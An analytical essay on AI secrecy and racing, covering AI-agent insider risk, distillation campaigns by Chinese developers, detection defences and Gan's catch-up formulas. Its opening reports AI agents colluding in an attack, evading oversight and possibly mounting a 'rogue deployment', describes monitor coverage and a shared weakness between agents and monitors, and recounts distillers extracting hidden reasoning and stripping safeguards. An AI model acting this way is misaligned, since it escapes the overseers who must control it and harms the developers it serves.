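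These agents were working under test conditions that encouraged hacking, so their behaviour may not be typical. But the concern extends beyond one company. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

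The number of agents that joined in illustrates that AI insiders are more likely than human ones to misbehave together. Suppose that each of 1,000 employees has an independent 0.5% chance of being a spy, and that an AI model has a 0.5% chance of a hidden flaw that makes every copy leak. The expected number of leakers is five among either 1,000 employees or 1,000 copies. But the chance of at least one leaker is 99.3% with the employees and only 0.5% with the copies, in which case all 1,000 leak. The 0.5% for the model is only for comparison, and real copies don't behave identically, since about 500 of the agents on the message board didn't join the attack. But copies are far more alike than people are, and dividing them into compartments helps less if every compartment has the same flaw.

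In some respects, a developer can control AI agents much more tightly than staff. It can give an agent only the files for one task and erase its notes afterwards, whereas an employee can take years of experience to a competitor. This works less well if the developer trains its models on its own research, because the weights may then contain its methods, and a thief who copied the weights would get the methods too.

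A developer can also check every action before an agent takes it. In August 2026, Anthropic's system examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system reviews what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people examine roughly the 50 most urgent. Human employees would be unlikely to accept this much monitoring. But because AI does nearly all of the checking, a weakness shared by the agents and their monitors could let a leak go unnoticed.

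Confining agents slows work, just as compartmentalising people does. When OpenAI discovered the intrusion into its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, evidence of the Astra model's hacking ability led OpenAI to confine it to more secure computers. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in a week. Researchers moved computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The company kept its chips busy but did less work on its most capable models, which matter most in a race.

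Replacing people with AI would probably reduce the most common leaks, which come from careless talk, bribery and staff changing jobs. The reduction would be small until the number of human insiders fell to the low hundreds, and large only if a few dozen people remained or the secrets were well compartmentalized. But the developer would then depend on a few models whose failures could expose everything at once. Whether the total risk falls depends on how likely such a failure is, and after July 2026 it is hard to argue that the chance is as low as 0.5% a year. For now, replacing people looks more like trading frequent small losses for rare large ones than a clear gain in security. That could change if developers learn to confine their agents reliably, because it is much easier to revoke an agent's access than to erase what a person remembers.

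## Can a leader keep its methods secret while selling access to its models?

Even a developer with no spies on its staff and no flaws in its software would reveal some information whenever its model answered a customer's question. It can't withhold the answers, because they are the product. Rivals can buy them or get them from someone who has.

### What a product reveals

When a leader releases a model, followers learn at least that something can be done, as happened with OpenAI's first reasoning models. A leader can reveal this much without selling anything. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of a Claude model that the company had not released. Every rival now knows that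 a language model can do mathematics at this level, although none of them can query that model.

A customer can find out much more. Prices and response times give a rough idea of how much computing power an answer takes. By asking a few thousand test questions, a customer can learn where the model is strong, how it breaks up a long task and when it stops to check its work. This gives the follower's engineers a specific target.

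Rivals can also use the model in their own AI research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and study new model architectures. Z.ai had Claude grade its models' answers and write training tasks. A leader that sells a good research assistant may therefore speed up its rivals' research as well as its own.

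### How distillation works

The most useful thing a follower can take from a product is training data. Suppose its own model is poor at debugging. Its engineers collect 10,000 faulty programs and send them to the leader's model (the teacher), which explains each fault and writes a corrected version. They run the corrected programs, throw away those that still fail, and train their own model (the student) on the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

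−[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(tₙ)],

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives each one after reading the question and the tokens before it. The student thus becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. With enough examples, it also gets better at debugging programs that neither model has seen.

In the version that Google researchers published in 2015, the student also received the probability the teacher assigned to each possible answer, such as 70% that a picture showed a wolf and 25% that it showed a husky. Someone who buys access to a language model usually gets only the finished text, which makes the model's written reasoning especially valuable. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, but the working can run to hundreds of steps, all of which the student can imitate.

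A small project may need only a few thousand answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those to further train one of Alibaba's models. Reuters described the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

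Distillation doesn't copy the teacher model's weights or reveal how its developer trained it. Toner told the Senate that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, but that the developer still needs the rest of the training pipeline. Like other spillovers, distillation becomes less useful as the follower catches up.

The teacher's safeguards don't carry over either. In Anthropic's experiments, a model distilled from Claude could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking that Claude's safeguards block. It could do so even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, apparently because general reasoning ability had transferred.

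A leader can therefore sell access and still keep most of its methods secret. But a follower may not need those methods if it can train on the outputs of the leader's models.

### What American developers have reported

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all disclosed large-scale attempts by others to distil their models, according to Just Security. The News reports that OpenAI sent a memo to a congressional committee saying that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. Taipei Times (2026) took the memo as a sign that OpenAI's efforts to block distillation had not eliminated it.

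Anthropic gave the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

By September Anthropic had reported much larger numbers and attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers. Its figures for five of them cover different periods, so the last column gives daily averages.

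| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter to American lawmakers in June. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives the letter's figure as 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. If the later total is right, either Alibaba collected well over 100 million more by the end of July, or Anthropic had missed most of the earlier traffic. Either possibility suggests that the defences were weak at the time.

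According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days. It kept at least some of the exchanges for training, which gave it realistic questions as well as good answers.

These are one company's counts of its rivals' behaviour, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind them. But the American government broadly agrees with them. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core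 of their development strategy.

Some details in the advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1, so DeepSeek could have used it for later versions but not for R1.

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. DeepSeek did not immediately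 answer Reuters' questions in February, and Alibaba did not respond in November.

The ministry is right that the technique is common. Google distils its large Gemini models to make the cheaper Flash versions, as Toner noted. Prominent American developers also borrow from Chinese ones by building products on their open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But Google owns the models it distils, and anyone may download an open model. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, and using fake accounts is hard to describe as normal commercial practice.

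### How much of the catching up it explains

A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner expressed a view similar to theirs in April, before the largest distillation campaigns became known.

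Copied answers can't replace most of the text used to train a leading model, which runs to many trillions of words. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 300 billion tokens if they averaged 2,000 tokens each (an assumption, since Anthropic gives no average). Distillation matters more in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason through problems, write software and use tools. The campaigns targeted these skills, which many benchmarks also measure.

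The timing fits poorly with Washington's view. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, an American think tank on technology and security, charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or near the start of the campaigns the agencies describe, and the gap widened while those campaigns were under way. But earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened further without distillation.

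Recent models may depend on it more. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, only a few weeks after Fable 5 came out, and American export controls had taken Fable 5 off the market for part of that time. If the agencies are right, a follower can copy a skill from a leader's newest model within about a month. Anthropic gives a slightly different account, in which nearly all of Moonshot's relayed requests went to Opus, a weaker model than Fable.

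This evidence better supports calling distillation "one factor among several." It could still be the largest single spillover, because outsiders know of few thefts and staff moves, while distillation has involved hundreds of millions of exchanges. A cleaner estimate of its effect would require training the same model with and without the copied answers. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, which shows that the method is powerful but not how much any Chinese model gained from it.

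### Defences that also affect honest customers

A distiller tries to look like many ordinary customers. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds, which a busy coding agent could also produce. If Moonshot's 300,000 relayed requests were spread evenly over its network of 5,380 accounts, each account would have sent fewer than six a day.

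The pattern is visible only when accounts are compared. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful, data-driven analysis, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The company uses classifiers to look for this repetition, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. AI suits this work because no human team could compare millions of conversations a day.

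Even a good detector could ban more honest customers than distillers. Suppose a developer has 5 million accounts and distillers control 5,000 of them. A detector that catches 90% of those 5,000 accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would ban 4,500 distiller accounts and about 5,000 honest ones. The distillers would open new accounts, and some of the honest customers would move to a competitor. Toner warned the Senate about this trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

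Banned accounts are easy to replace. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Uren describes the grey market that supplies such accounts, in which intermediaries sell Chinese users access to Claude for as much as 70% to 90% below the official price. The intermediaries provide foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents, and when an identity check must be done in person, they travel to low-income countries and recruit people to take it. Some of them also sell logs of their customers' conversations to model developers. A follower that buys the logs doesn't need to contact the leader's servers, and the original questions may have come from students or programmers with no interest in distillation.

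Developers can also make each answer less useful for training. Claude's service returns a coded reference to the model's reasoning instead of the full text, so customers can continue a conversation without seeing how the model reached its answer. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek got round this by saving the reference, opening a new session and getting Claude to convert it back into text. Another developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Hiding the reasoning probably makes distillation more expensive, but it also makes it harder for honest customers to find out why an answer is wrong.

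The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. With the detector in the example above, more than half of the customers receiving worse answers would be honest, and none of them would know their answers had been altered. The distillers might notice sooner, because the agencies also report that Chinese developers run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures.

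Some defences have worked. Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of Anthropic's safeguards. It switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because it thought their safeguards were weaker. One developer's success can move the problem to its least protected competitor. Better cooperation would help, but Toner said that companies' lawyers, fearing antitrust liability, advise them to limit what they share about distillation. Toner asked the Justice Department for clearer guidance.

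Restricting access is the most reliable defence. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Uren argues that the export controls that briefly covered Anthropic's best models in June probably also stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models.

### Keeping the best model inside

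A leader could go further and not sell access to its best model. This would prevent distillation and deny rivals a research tool. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, expected the motive to deny rivals this tool to strengthen as AI took over more research, since a company has little reason to give competitors the tools that speed up its own work. Google already had an internal coding assistant trained on its proprietary data. A leader that stopped selling access could also switch the chips that now serve customers to research.

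The obvious cost is revenue. If a company has C in cash, spends s a month and earns r a month, its money lasts

C / (s − r) months.

Suppose a leader has $60 billion in cash, and each month it spends $5 billion and earns $4 billion. These round numbers are hypothetical.

| What it sells | Monthly shortfall | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $1 billion | 60 months |
| Only older models, for half the income | $3 billion | 20 months |
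| Nothing, and it gives up $1 billion a month of chips that served customers | $4 billion | 15 months |
| Nothing, and it keeps all its chips | $5 billion | 12 months |

If spending also grew by 5% a month, as it might in a race for chips, the leader that sold nothing and kept its chips would run out of money in just under ten months. Investors could extend any of these periods, but they would be funding a company that might never sell its best product.

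The benefit of withholding access depends on how much followers gain from distillation. With a gap of 8 points and a leak rate of 0.05, followers gain 0.4 points a month from spillovers. If half of that came from distillation, a year without it would set them back by at most 2.4 points, or about two months of the leader's recent progress. The leader would lose that advantage if the lost income slowed its research by more than 17%. At a leak rate of 0.10, with distillation as the only channel, the same year would set followers back by 9.6 points, or about eight months. A leader would have to be confident that its situation was close to the second case before giving up a year's income for secrecy alone.

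Much of what customers pay for is the same lead that followers copy, so releasing each model late would reduce both the copying and the product's value to customers. The leader's models improve by about 7 points in six months. If it held every model back for that long, followers 8 points behind its best internal model would be only 1 point behind its best product. They would have little left to copy, but customers would be paying for a model barely better than one they could download free.

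A developer that stops selling access to its models loses customer feedback as well as income. Customers bring problems its own staff would never think of, and their complaints show where its model fails. Anthropic suspected that Xiaomi had extended a free trial of one of its models to collect conversations for distillation, which suggests that such data is valuable to developers. Staff who use a model internally can provide some of this feedback, especially on AI research, but they are a poor substitute for customers such as hospitals, banks and schools.

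People who expect leaders to hoard their innovations point out that investors and wealthy parent companies have funded ambitious projects for years, and that armed forces routinely keep their best technology to themselves. If a company seemed close to building AI as capable as people, some investors might pay it to hold off selling. Sceptics answer that sales fund the next round of research, so a hoarder ends up with less money, fewer chips and eventually worse technology than a rival that sells and reinvests. If AI were already making the whole economy grow quickly, companies that had kept selling might soon be much richer than even a wealthy backer.

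The disagreement is mostly about time, because even those who are optimistic about hoarding accept that it fails in the long run. A year of hoarding may be enough if the leader expects its internal AI to speed up research dramatically within that year, and far too short if it doesn't. Sceptics also argue that a company with such powerful technology could get rich by selling products. The reply is that governments might tax or nationalise a company that became so dominant, and competitors might copy it.

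Competition further weakens the case for hoarding. If Anthropic withdrew its best model while OpenAI and Google kept selling theirs, followers would distil those instead, as Z.ai's switch suggests. They would lose only the skills in which Anthropic was ahead of the other two. Hoarding makes more sense for a leader far ahead of every other seller, or for a government that controls all the sellers. An agreement among competitors to withhold their products would raise much more serious antitrust problems than sharing a list of suspicious accounts would.

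Leading companies are nonetheless debating whether to keep their best models internal for safety reasons. Mills, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some employees want future models kept for internal use, while others want the companies to stop training new ones. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company is also responsible for how it trains the model and uses it internally.

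A policy adopted for safety would also reduce distillation, and it might survive commercial pressure better than one adopted for secrecy, since staff and regulators would have reasons to defend it. Mills describes the option of giving outsiders access only through narrower products for business, science or mathematics. A mathematics service that returned only finished proofs would expose much less than a general assistant. It might still reveal more than its developer intended, because distillation can transfer general reasoning ability from exchanges about other subjects.

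Withholding a model also makes stealing its weights more attractive to followers, because they can no longer buy its answers. Delaney and Acharya argue that a rival wanting to reach the frontier would have to steal the newest internal models instead of waiting for their release. A leader that stopped selling would therefore need stronger internal security while losing the income that pays for it.

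## What do race models predict as the leak rate falls to zero?

If a leader closed every channel, including software flaws, talkative staff and its own products, the leak rate, δ, would fall to zero. *Agreements Have a Clock*, the source of the gap formula, has the most explicit model of what would follow. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built the model to study agreements to pause AI development.

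In this model, secrecy delays the follower for only a limited time if the leader stops, but if the leader keeps going at full speed, its lead can grow without limit. Both effects are large only if the follower gets most of its progress from the leader, which the model assumes.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

The follower advances by a + δG each month, where a is its own research and δG is a share of the gap G. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks by that amount each month, quickly at first because the follower has a lot to learn from the leader. As the gap narrows, the spillovers fade, and the follower closes the rest of it almost entirely through its own research.

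The catch-up time follows from a small trick. Add the constant a/δ to the gap. The gap shrinks at the rate a + δG, which equals δ(G + a/δ), so the sum G + a/δ loses the same share of itself, δ, every month. It starts at G₀ + a/δ, where G₀ is the gap when the leader halts, and the follower draws level when only a/δ is left. The catch-up time is therefore

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, with u = δG₀/a.

The number u is the ratio of the follower's progress from spillovers to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, spillovers supply u/(1 + u), or 80%, of its progress. As δ falls to zero, T* approaches G₀/a, the time the follower would need with its own research alone.

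This also explains why the catch-up time can be much longer than the calendar lag. A follower that was keeping pace with the leader before the halt has a lag of G₀/(a + δG₀), so

T* / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

If a follower learns nothing from the leader, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 1, so a six-month lag takes six months to close. The ratio is higher when the follower depends more on spillovers. Anyone who knows the lag and the catch-up time can therefore calculate the share of progress that comes from spillovers.

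Suppose the lag is 6 months and the catch-up time is 12 months. Their ratio is 2, which gives a u of about 3.9 and a leak rate of about 0.133. If one unit of capability is what the leader normally gains in a month, the follower is 6 units behind and also gains one unit a month, about 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from the leader. The table shows what happens if the leak rate falls and the follower's own research stays the same. These figures are a worked example using Gan's formulas, and Gan does not report them.

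| Leak rate | Catch-up time if the leader stops | Gap after 1 year if it keeps going | Gap after 2 years | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.133 | 12 months | 6 units | 6 units | 6 units |
| 0.066 (half) | 16.3 months | 9.3 units | 10.8 units | 12 units |
| 0.013 (a tenth) | 24.9 months | 14.0 units | 20.7 units | 60 units |
| 0 | 29.5 months | 15.6 units | 25.1 units | no limit |

If the leader has stopped, halving the leak rate adds just over four months to the time the follower takes to catch up. Eliminating leaks adds 17.5 months, but the follower still catches up.

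Halving the follower's own research, for instance by denying it chips, would delay its catching up about as much as halving the leak rate would. But a follower with no leaks still catches up after 29.5 months, while one that relies on leaks alone never does, because leaks close only a fixed share of the remaining gap in any given period.

Gan derives a rule for small changes. Cutting the follower's own research by 10% adds a tenth of the calendar lag to the catch-up time. Cutting the leak rate by 10% adds a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a 12-month catch-up time and a 6-month lag, each cut adds 0.6 months. If the lag were 4 months, the cut in leaks would add 0.8 months and the cut in research 0.4. With an 8-month lag, the figures would be reversed.

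### When the leader keeps going

If the leader keeps moving at speed ν, the gap stops changing when the follower's two sources of progress together match that speed, which happens at a gap of

(ν − a) / δ.

In the example, this resting gap is 0.8/0.133, or 6 units, so the follower stays six months behind indefinitely. Whenever the leader pulls further ahead, the follower has more to learn from it and speeds up.

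Going faster therefore gains the leader little time. If it doubled its speed to two units a month, the gap would eventually grow to about 13.5 units, but that would put the follower only 6.8 months behind instead of 6. Without leaks, the follower would continue at 0.2 units a month whatever the leader did, so the leader would keep everything it gained from going faster.

When the leak rate is zero, the gap never settles at a fixed size. It grows by 0.8 units a month, or about 13% of its original size, and after a year it is 2.6 times as wide as at the start. If the leader then stopped and still leaked nothing, the follower would need more than six years to catch up.

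However, the difference between very few leaks and none takes a long time to matter. At a tenth of the original leak rate, the gap approaches a limit of 60 units, but after two years it is about 21 units, compared with 25 if there are no leaks. In a race that lasts a year or two, a leader that stops nine-tenths of the leaks gets most of the benefit of perfect secrecy. Stopping half of the leaks helps much less, since the gap less than doubles in two years.

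Secrecy also lowers the speed the leader needs to keep its lead. At the original leak rate, it must continue at full speed to stay 6 units ahead. With no leaks, a fifth of that speed is enough. The leader could then slow down or get further ahead, and the formula doesn't predict which it would choose.

### When research accelerates

The simple formulas assume that both sides do research at a constant speed, but the full model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) does not. It covers the period from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering (capability 0) to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every intellectual task (capability 1). Gan explains that research would accelerate during this period because developers have more computing power each month and use their own improving models to do the research.

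Computing power doubles every six months in the model, roughly the historical trend for training AI. Quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so this growth alone makes research twice as fast each year. Better models also make research ten times as fast at capability 1 as at capability 0, with the same computing power. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1, and about 15 of them to get halfway. In the simplest notation, the follower's speed is

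a × 2^(t/12) × 10^F + δG,

where t is the number of months since the start and F is the follower's own capability. The first part is its own research, which now accelerates, and the second is the same spillover term as before. The follower starts six months behind, and Gan sets a and δ so that it would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted at the start. This gives a leak rate of 0.106, with spillovers supplying 81% of the follower's progress at first.

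| Change | Catch-up time, constant speed | Catch-up time, full model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12 months |
| Follower's own research cut by 25% | 13.8 months | 13.5 months |
| Leak rate halved | 16.3 months | 14.9 months |
| Leak rate cut to a tenth | 24.9 months | 18.9 months |
| No leaks | 29.5 months | 20.3 months |

The first three results for the full model are Gan's, and the last two are calculated from the same equations. Secrecy has a smaller effect in the full model because the follower's own research speeds up during the delay. By month 20, computing power alone has made that research more than three times as fast. Complete secrecy still cuts the follower's average speed by about 40%.

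Secrecy also delays the follower less if it comes late. If both sides stopped advancing for two years while their computing power grew, the follower's own research would become four times as fast, while the leak rate would stay the same. The follower could then catch a halted leader in 5.7 months. Closing every leak at that point would add only about two months to the catch-up time, compared with more than eight at the start.

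Stopping leaks has a large effect even in the full model if the leader keeps going. By the equations, a leader at full speed reaches capability 1, where its AI surpasses the best human experts, after 18 months. At that point, a follower with the usual leaks is just over a third of the way there and about five months behind. A follower without leaks is about 19 months behind and has not quite reached capability 0, where software engineering is automated.

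### Where the 81% comes from

The 81% follows from the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time. Gan did not measure how much followers gain from leaks. Both inputs come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026. The group wrote that the United States was about 4 to 8 months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. It described the proposals as tentative and said it had worked on them for most of a week.

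The lag agrees reasonably well with benchmark measurements, but there is no comparable evidence for the catch-up time because no leader has ever halted. The AI Futures Project estimated that catching up would take a year, much longer than the lag, because it thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. Gan's 81% therefore isn't independent evidence that followers depend on leaks, because it is the forecasters' belief expressed as a percentage.

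The result is also very sensitive to the lag. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, Gan finds that a 4-month lag implies spillovers supply 94% of the follower's progress, and an 8-month lag implies 58%. Both lags are within the forecasters' range. In the constant-speed version, a follower cut off from all leaks would need about 67 months with the 4-month lag and 19 with the 8-month lag. The length of the race hardly affects the share, which rises only to 82% if the leader takes 36 months instead of 18.

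Estimates of computing power allow a rough check. In the full model, the follower's own research is as fast as the leader's would be if the leader had only 1.7% of its computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computing power as training DeepSeek's V3.2, which would put DeepSeek's at about 6% of the leader's. Under Gan's assumptions, a follower with that share and equally good researchers would do research a quarter as fast as the leader at the same level of capability. To stay six months behind, it would need spillovers for only about 65% of its progress.

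This check is crude, because one training run is a poor guide to a company's total research spending and the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. The follower's researchers may also get less out of each chip. Still, Gan's 81% looks more like a high estimate than a central one.

### Followers that can do without leaks

A leader can't tell from a follower's six-month lag how much secrecy would harm that follower. Gan compares followers that start with the same six-month lag and speed but depend on leaks to different degrees. The last column, calculated from Gan's equations, shows how long each would need without leaks.

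| Share of progress from spillovers | Own research speed relative to the leader's | Catch-up time with leaks | Catch-up time without leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 20.3 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 12.6 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 9.2 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |

The benefit of secrecy shrinks quickly as followers become more self-sufficient. Complete secrecy delays the most dependent follower by more than eight months, but it delays one that gets 41% of its progress from the leader by only about a month and a half. It does not delay a follower that has kept up entirely through its own research. Such a follower catches a halted leader in six months and, in the model, would need about half the leader's computing power to have kept up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

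Secrecy barely affects the followers that catch up soonest. If Chinese developers obtained many more chips, for example, the leader would have a shorter lead and secrecy would do less to extend it. Export controls and good security therefore support each other, because a follower short of chips has to rely more on what it can learn from the leader.

### Does a wider gap mean more to learn?

All these results assume that spillovers grow in proportion to the gap. This seems plausible for small gaps, but at some point a follower may be too far behind to use what it learns from the leader. For example, a company that has never trained a large model can't do much with the leader's notes on training a huge one.

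Economists have studied the same problem in countries that adopt foreign technology. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared two ways in which a country might learn from the most productive one. Let r be the country's productivity as a share of the leader's, and let c be a number that rises with the education of its people. Spillovers then add one of these amounts to the country's growth rate:

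- without a cap: c(1/r − 1)
- with a cap: c(1 − r)

The two formulas give similar results for a country close to the leader. For a country with a tenth of the leader's productivity, the uncapped formula gives spillover growth of 9c and the capped one only 0.9c. If spillovers are uncapped, every country eventually grows as fast as the leader, however far behind it is. With a cap, a country keeps falling further behind if its own growth plus c is less than the leader's growth.

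Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 supported the capped formula. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that a country needed an average of about 1.8 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up with the United States in productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below this level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years, though they don't regard this count as a formal test. *Productivity Growth, Human Capital, and Technology Spillovers* (2013) studied 12 industries in 231 European regions and found that spillovers were strongest in regions that were close to the leader and had a well-educated population.

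Spillovers in Gan's model have no cap, so even a small leak eventually brings the follower up to the leader's speed. A cap would make secrecy far more effective. Suppose the follower in the worked example can never absorb more than one unit a month from the leader, however wide the gap. It needs 0.8 units a month from the leader to keep pace. If the leader stopped a little over a fifth of the leaks, and the cap fell in proportion, the follower would get less than it needed and fall further behind every month. In Gan's version, the same cut would widen the gap from 6 units to about 7.5, where it would stay.

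Today's leading followers show little sign of having reached such a cap. DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI did, which suggests that it could use what it learned. The comparison with countries is also loose, since a company full of AI researchers has little in common with a nation where most adults have hardly been to school. The cap is more likely to matter later, if secrecy or a shortage of chips widens the gap to several years. The follower might then get much less from each remaining leak than Gan's formula predicts.

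### What a leaked idea is worth without chips

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to schooling may be computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with old and new methods and measured how much computing power the new ones saved. Most of the improvements saved about the same proportion at every size they tested, but the transformer saved more as the target got harder. An older design, the LSTM, needed about 8 times as much computing power as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The team estimated, by extrapolation, that at 2023 training budgets, replacing the LSTM with an early transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of 352.

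The transformer's central idea is short enough to leak in a phone call, but by these figures its value depends heavily on how much computing power the recipient has. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (learned numbers, including its weights), so the extrapolation is long, and small errors in the measured trend would change the final factor a lot. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports a similar dependence on computing power. In its tests, advances that depend on large amounts of computing power did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, while other advances helped models of every size.

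If this pattern holds, the leak rate depends on how many chips the follower has as well as on the leader's security. A follower with few chips gains less from the same stolen method, so export controls reduce δ as well as a. Gan varies the two separately, which probably understates how much a chip shortage would affect a follower that depends on leaks.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that new methods may have favoured large training runs partly because developers were making their runs larger and looked for methods that worked well at that scale. A company with a fixed supply of chips might instead look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent.

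A follower short of chips could also rediscover many methods itself. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computing power used to develop 36 innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. But half of the innovations may provide much less than half of the benefit. On a logarithmic scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could account for at 2023 levels of computing power to two changes that become more valuable as computing power grows.

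### Can leaks close a gap that comes from chips?

In Gan's formula, spillovers continue until the follower has caught up. This is realistic if the leader is ahead because it knows more, but if it is ahead because it has more chips, the follower may not catch up even with all the leader's knowledge. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled what happens when every developer gets each efficiency improvement at once. In four years, for instance, the cost of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 to $5. This let many more people build such a program, but it also let anyone with $1,000 build a better one. In their model, the biggest spenders stay ahead even with no secrets, unless performance reaches a ceiling where more computing power hardly helps.

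Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences among the best models to computing power, and they likewise conclude that developers without enough of it will probably fall behind at the frontier. This percentage can't be compared directly with Gan's 81%, because it describes why some models score higher than others, while Gan's figure describes where a follower's monthly progress comes from. But if much of the gap comes from computing power, leaked methods can close only the rest, and secrecy protects less of the lead than Gan's formula suggests. Stolen weights and copied answers are partial exceptions, because they give the follower some of the results of the leader's computing power as well as its knowledge.

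*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) is more optimistic about developers with little computing power. In its model they eventually catch up, because improvements in hardware and methods reach everyone. Secrecy could slow this considerably, but they would still catch up unless shared progress stopped completely. Gan's model also has a different long-run outcome when the leak rate is exactly zero, because any leak limits how large the gap can grow. In both models, these effects may take too long to matter in a race lasting a few years.

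### How each side might respond

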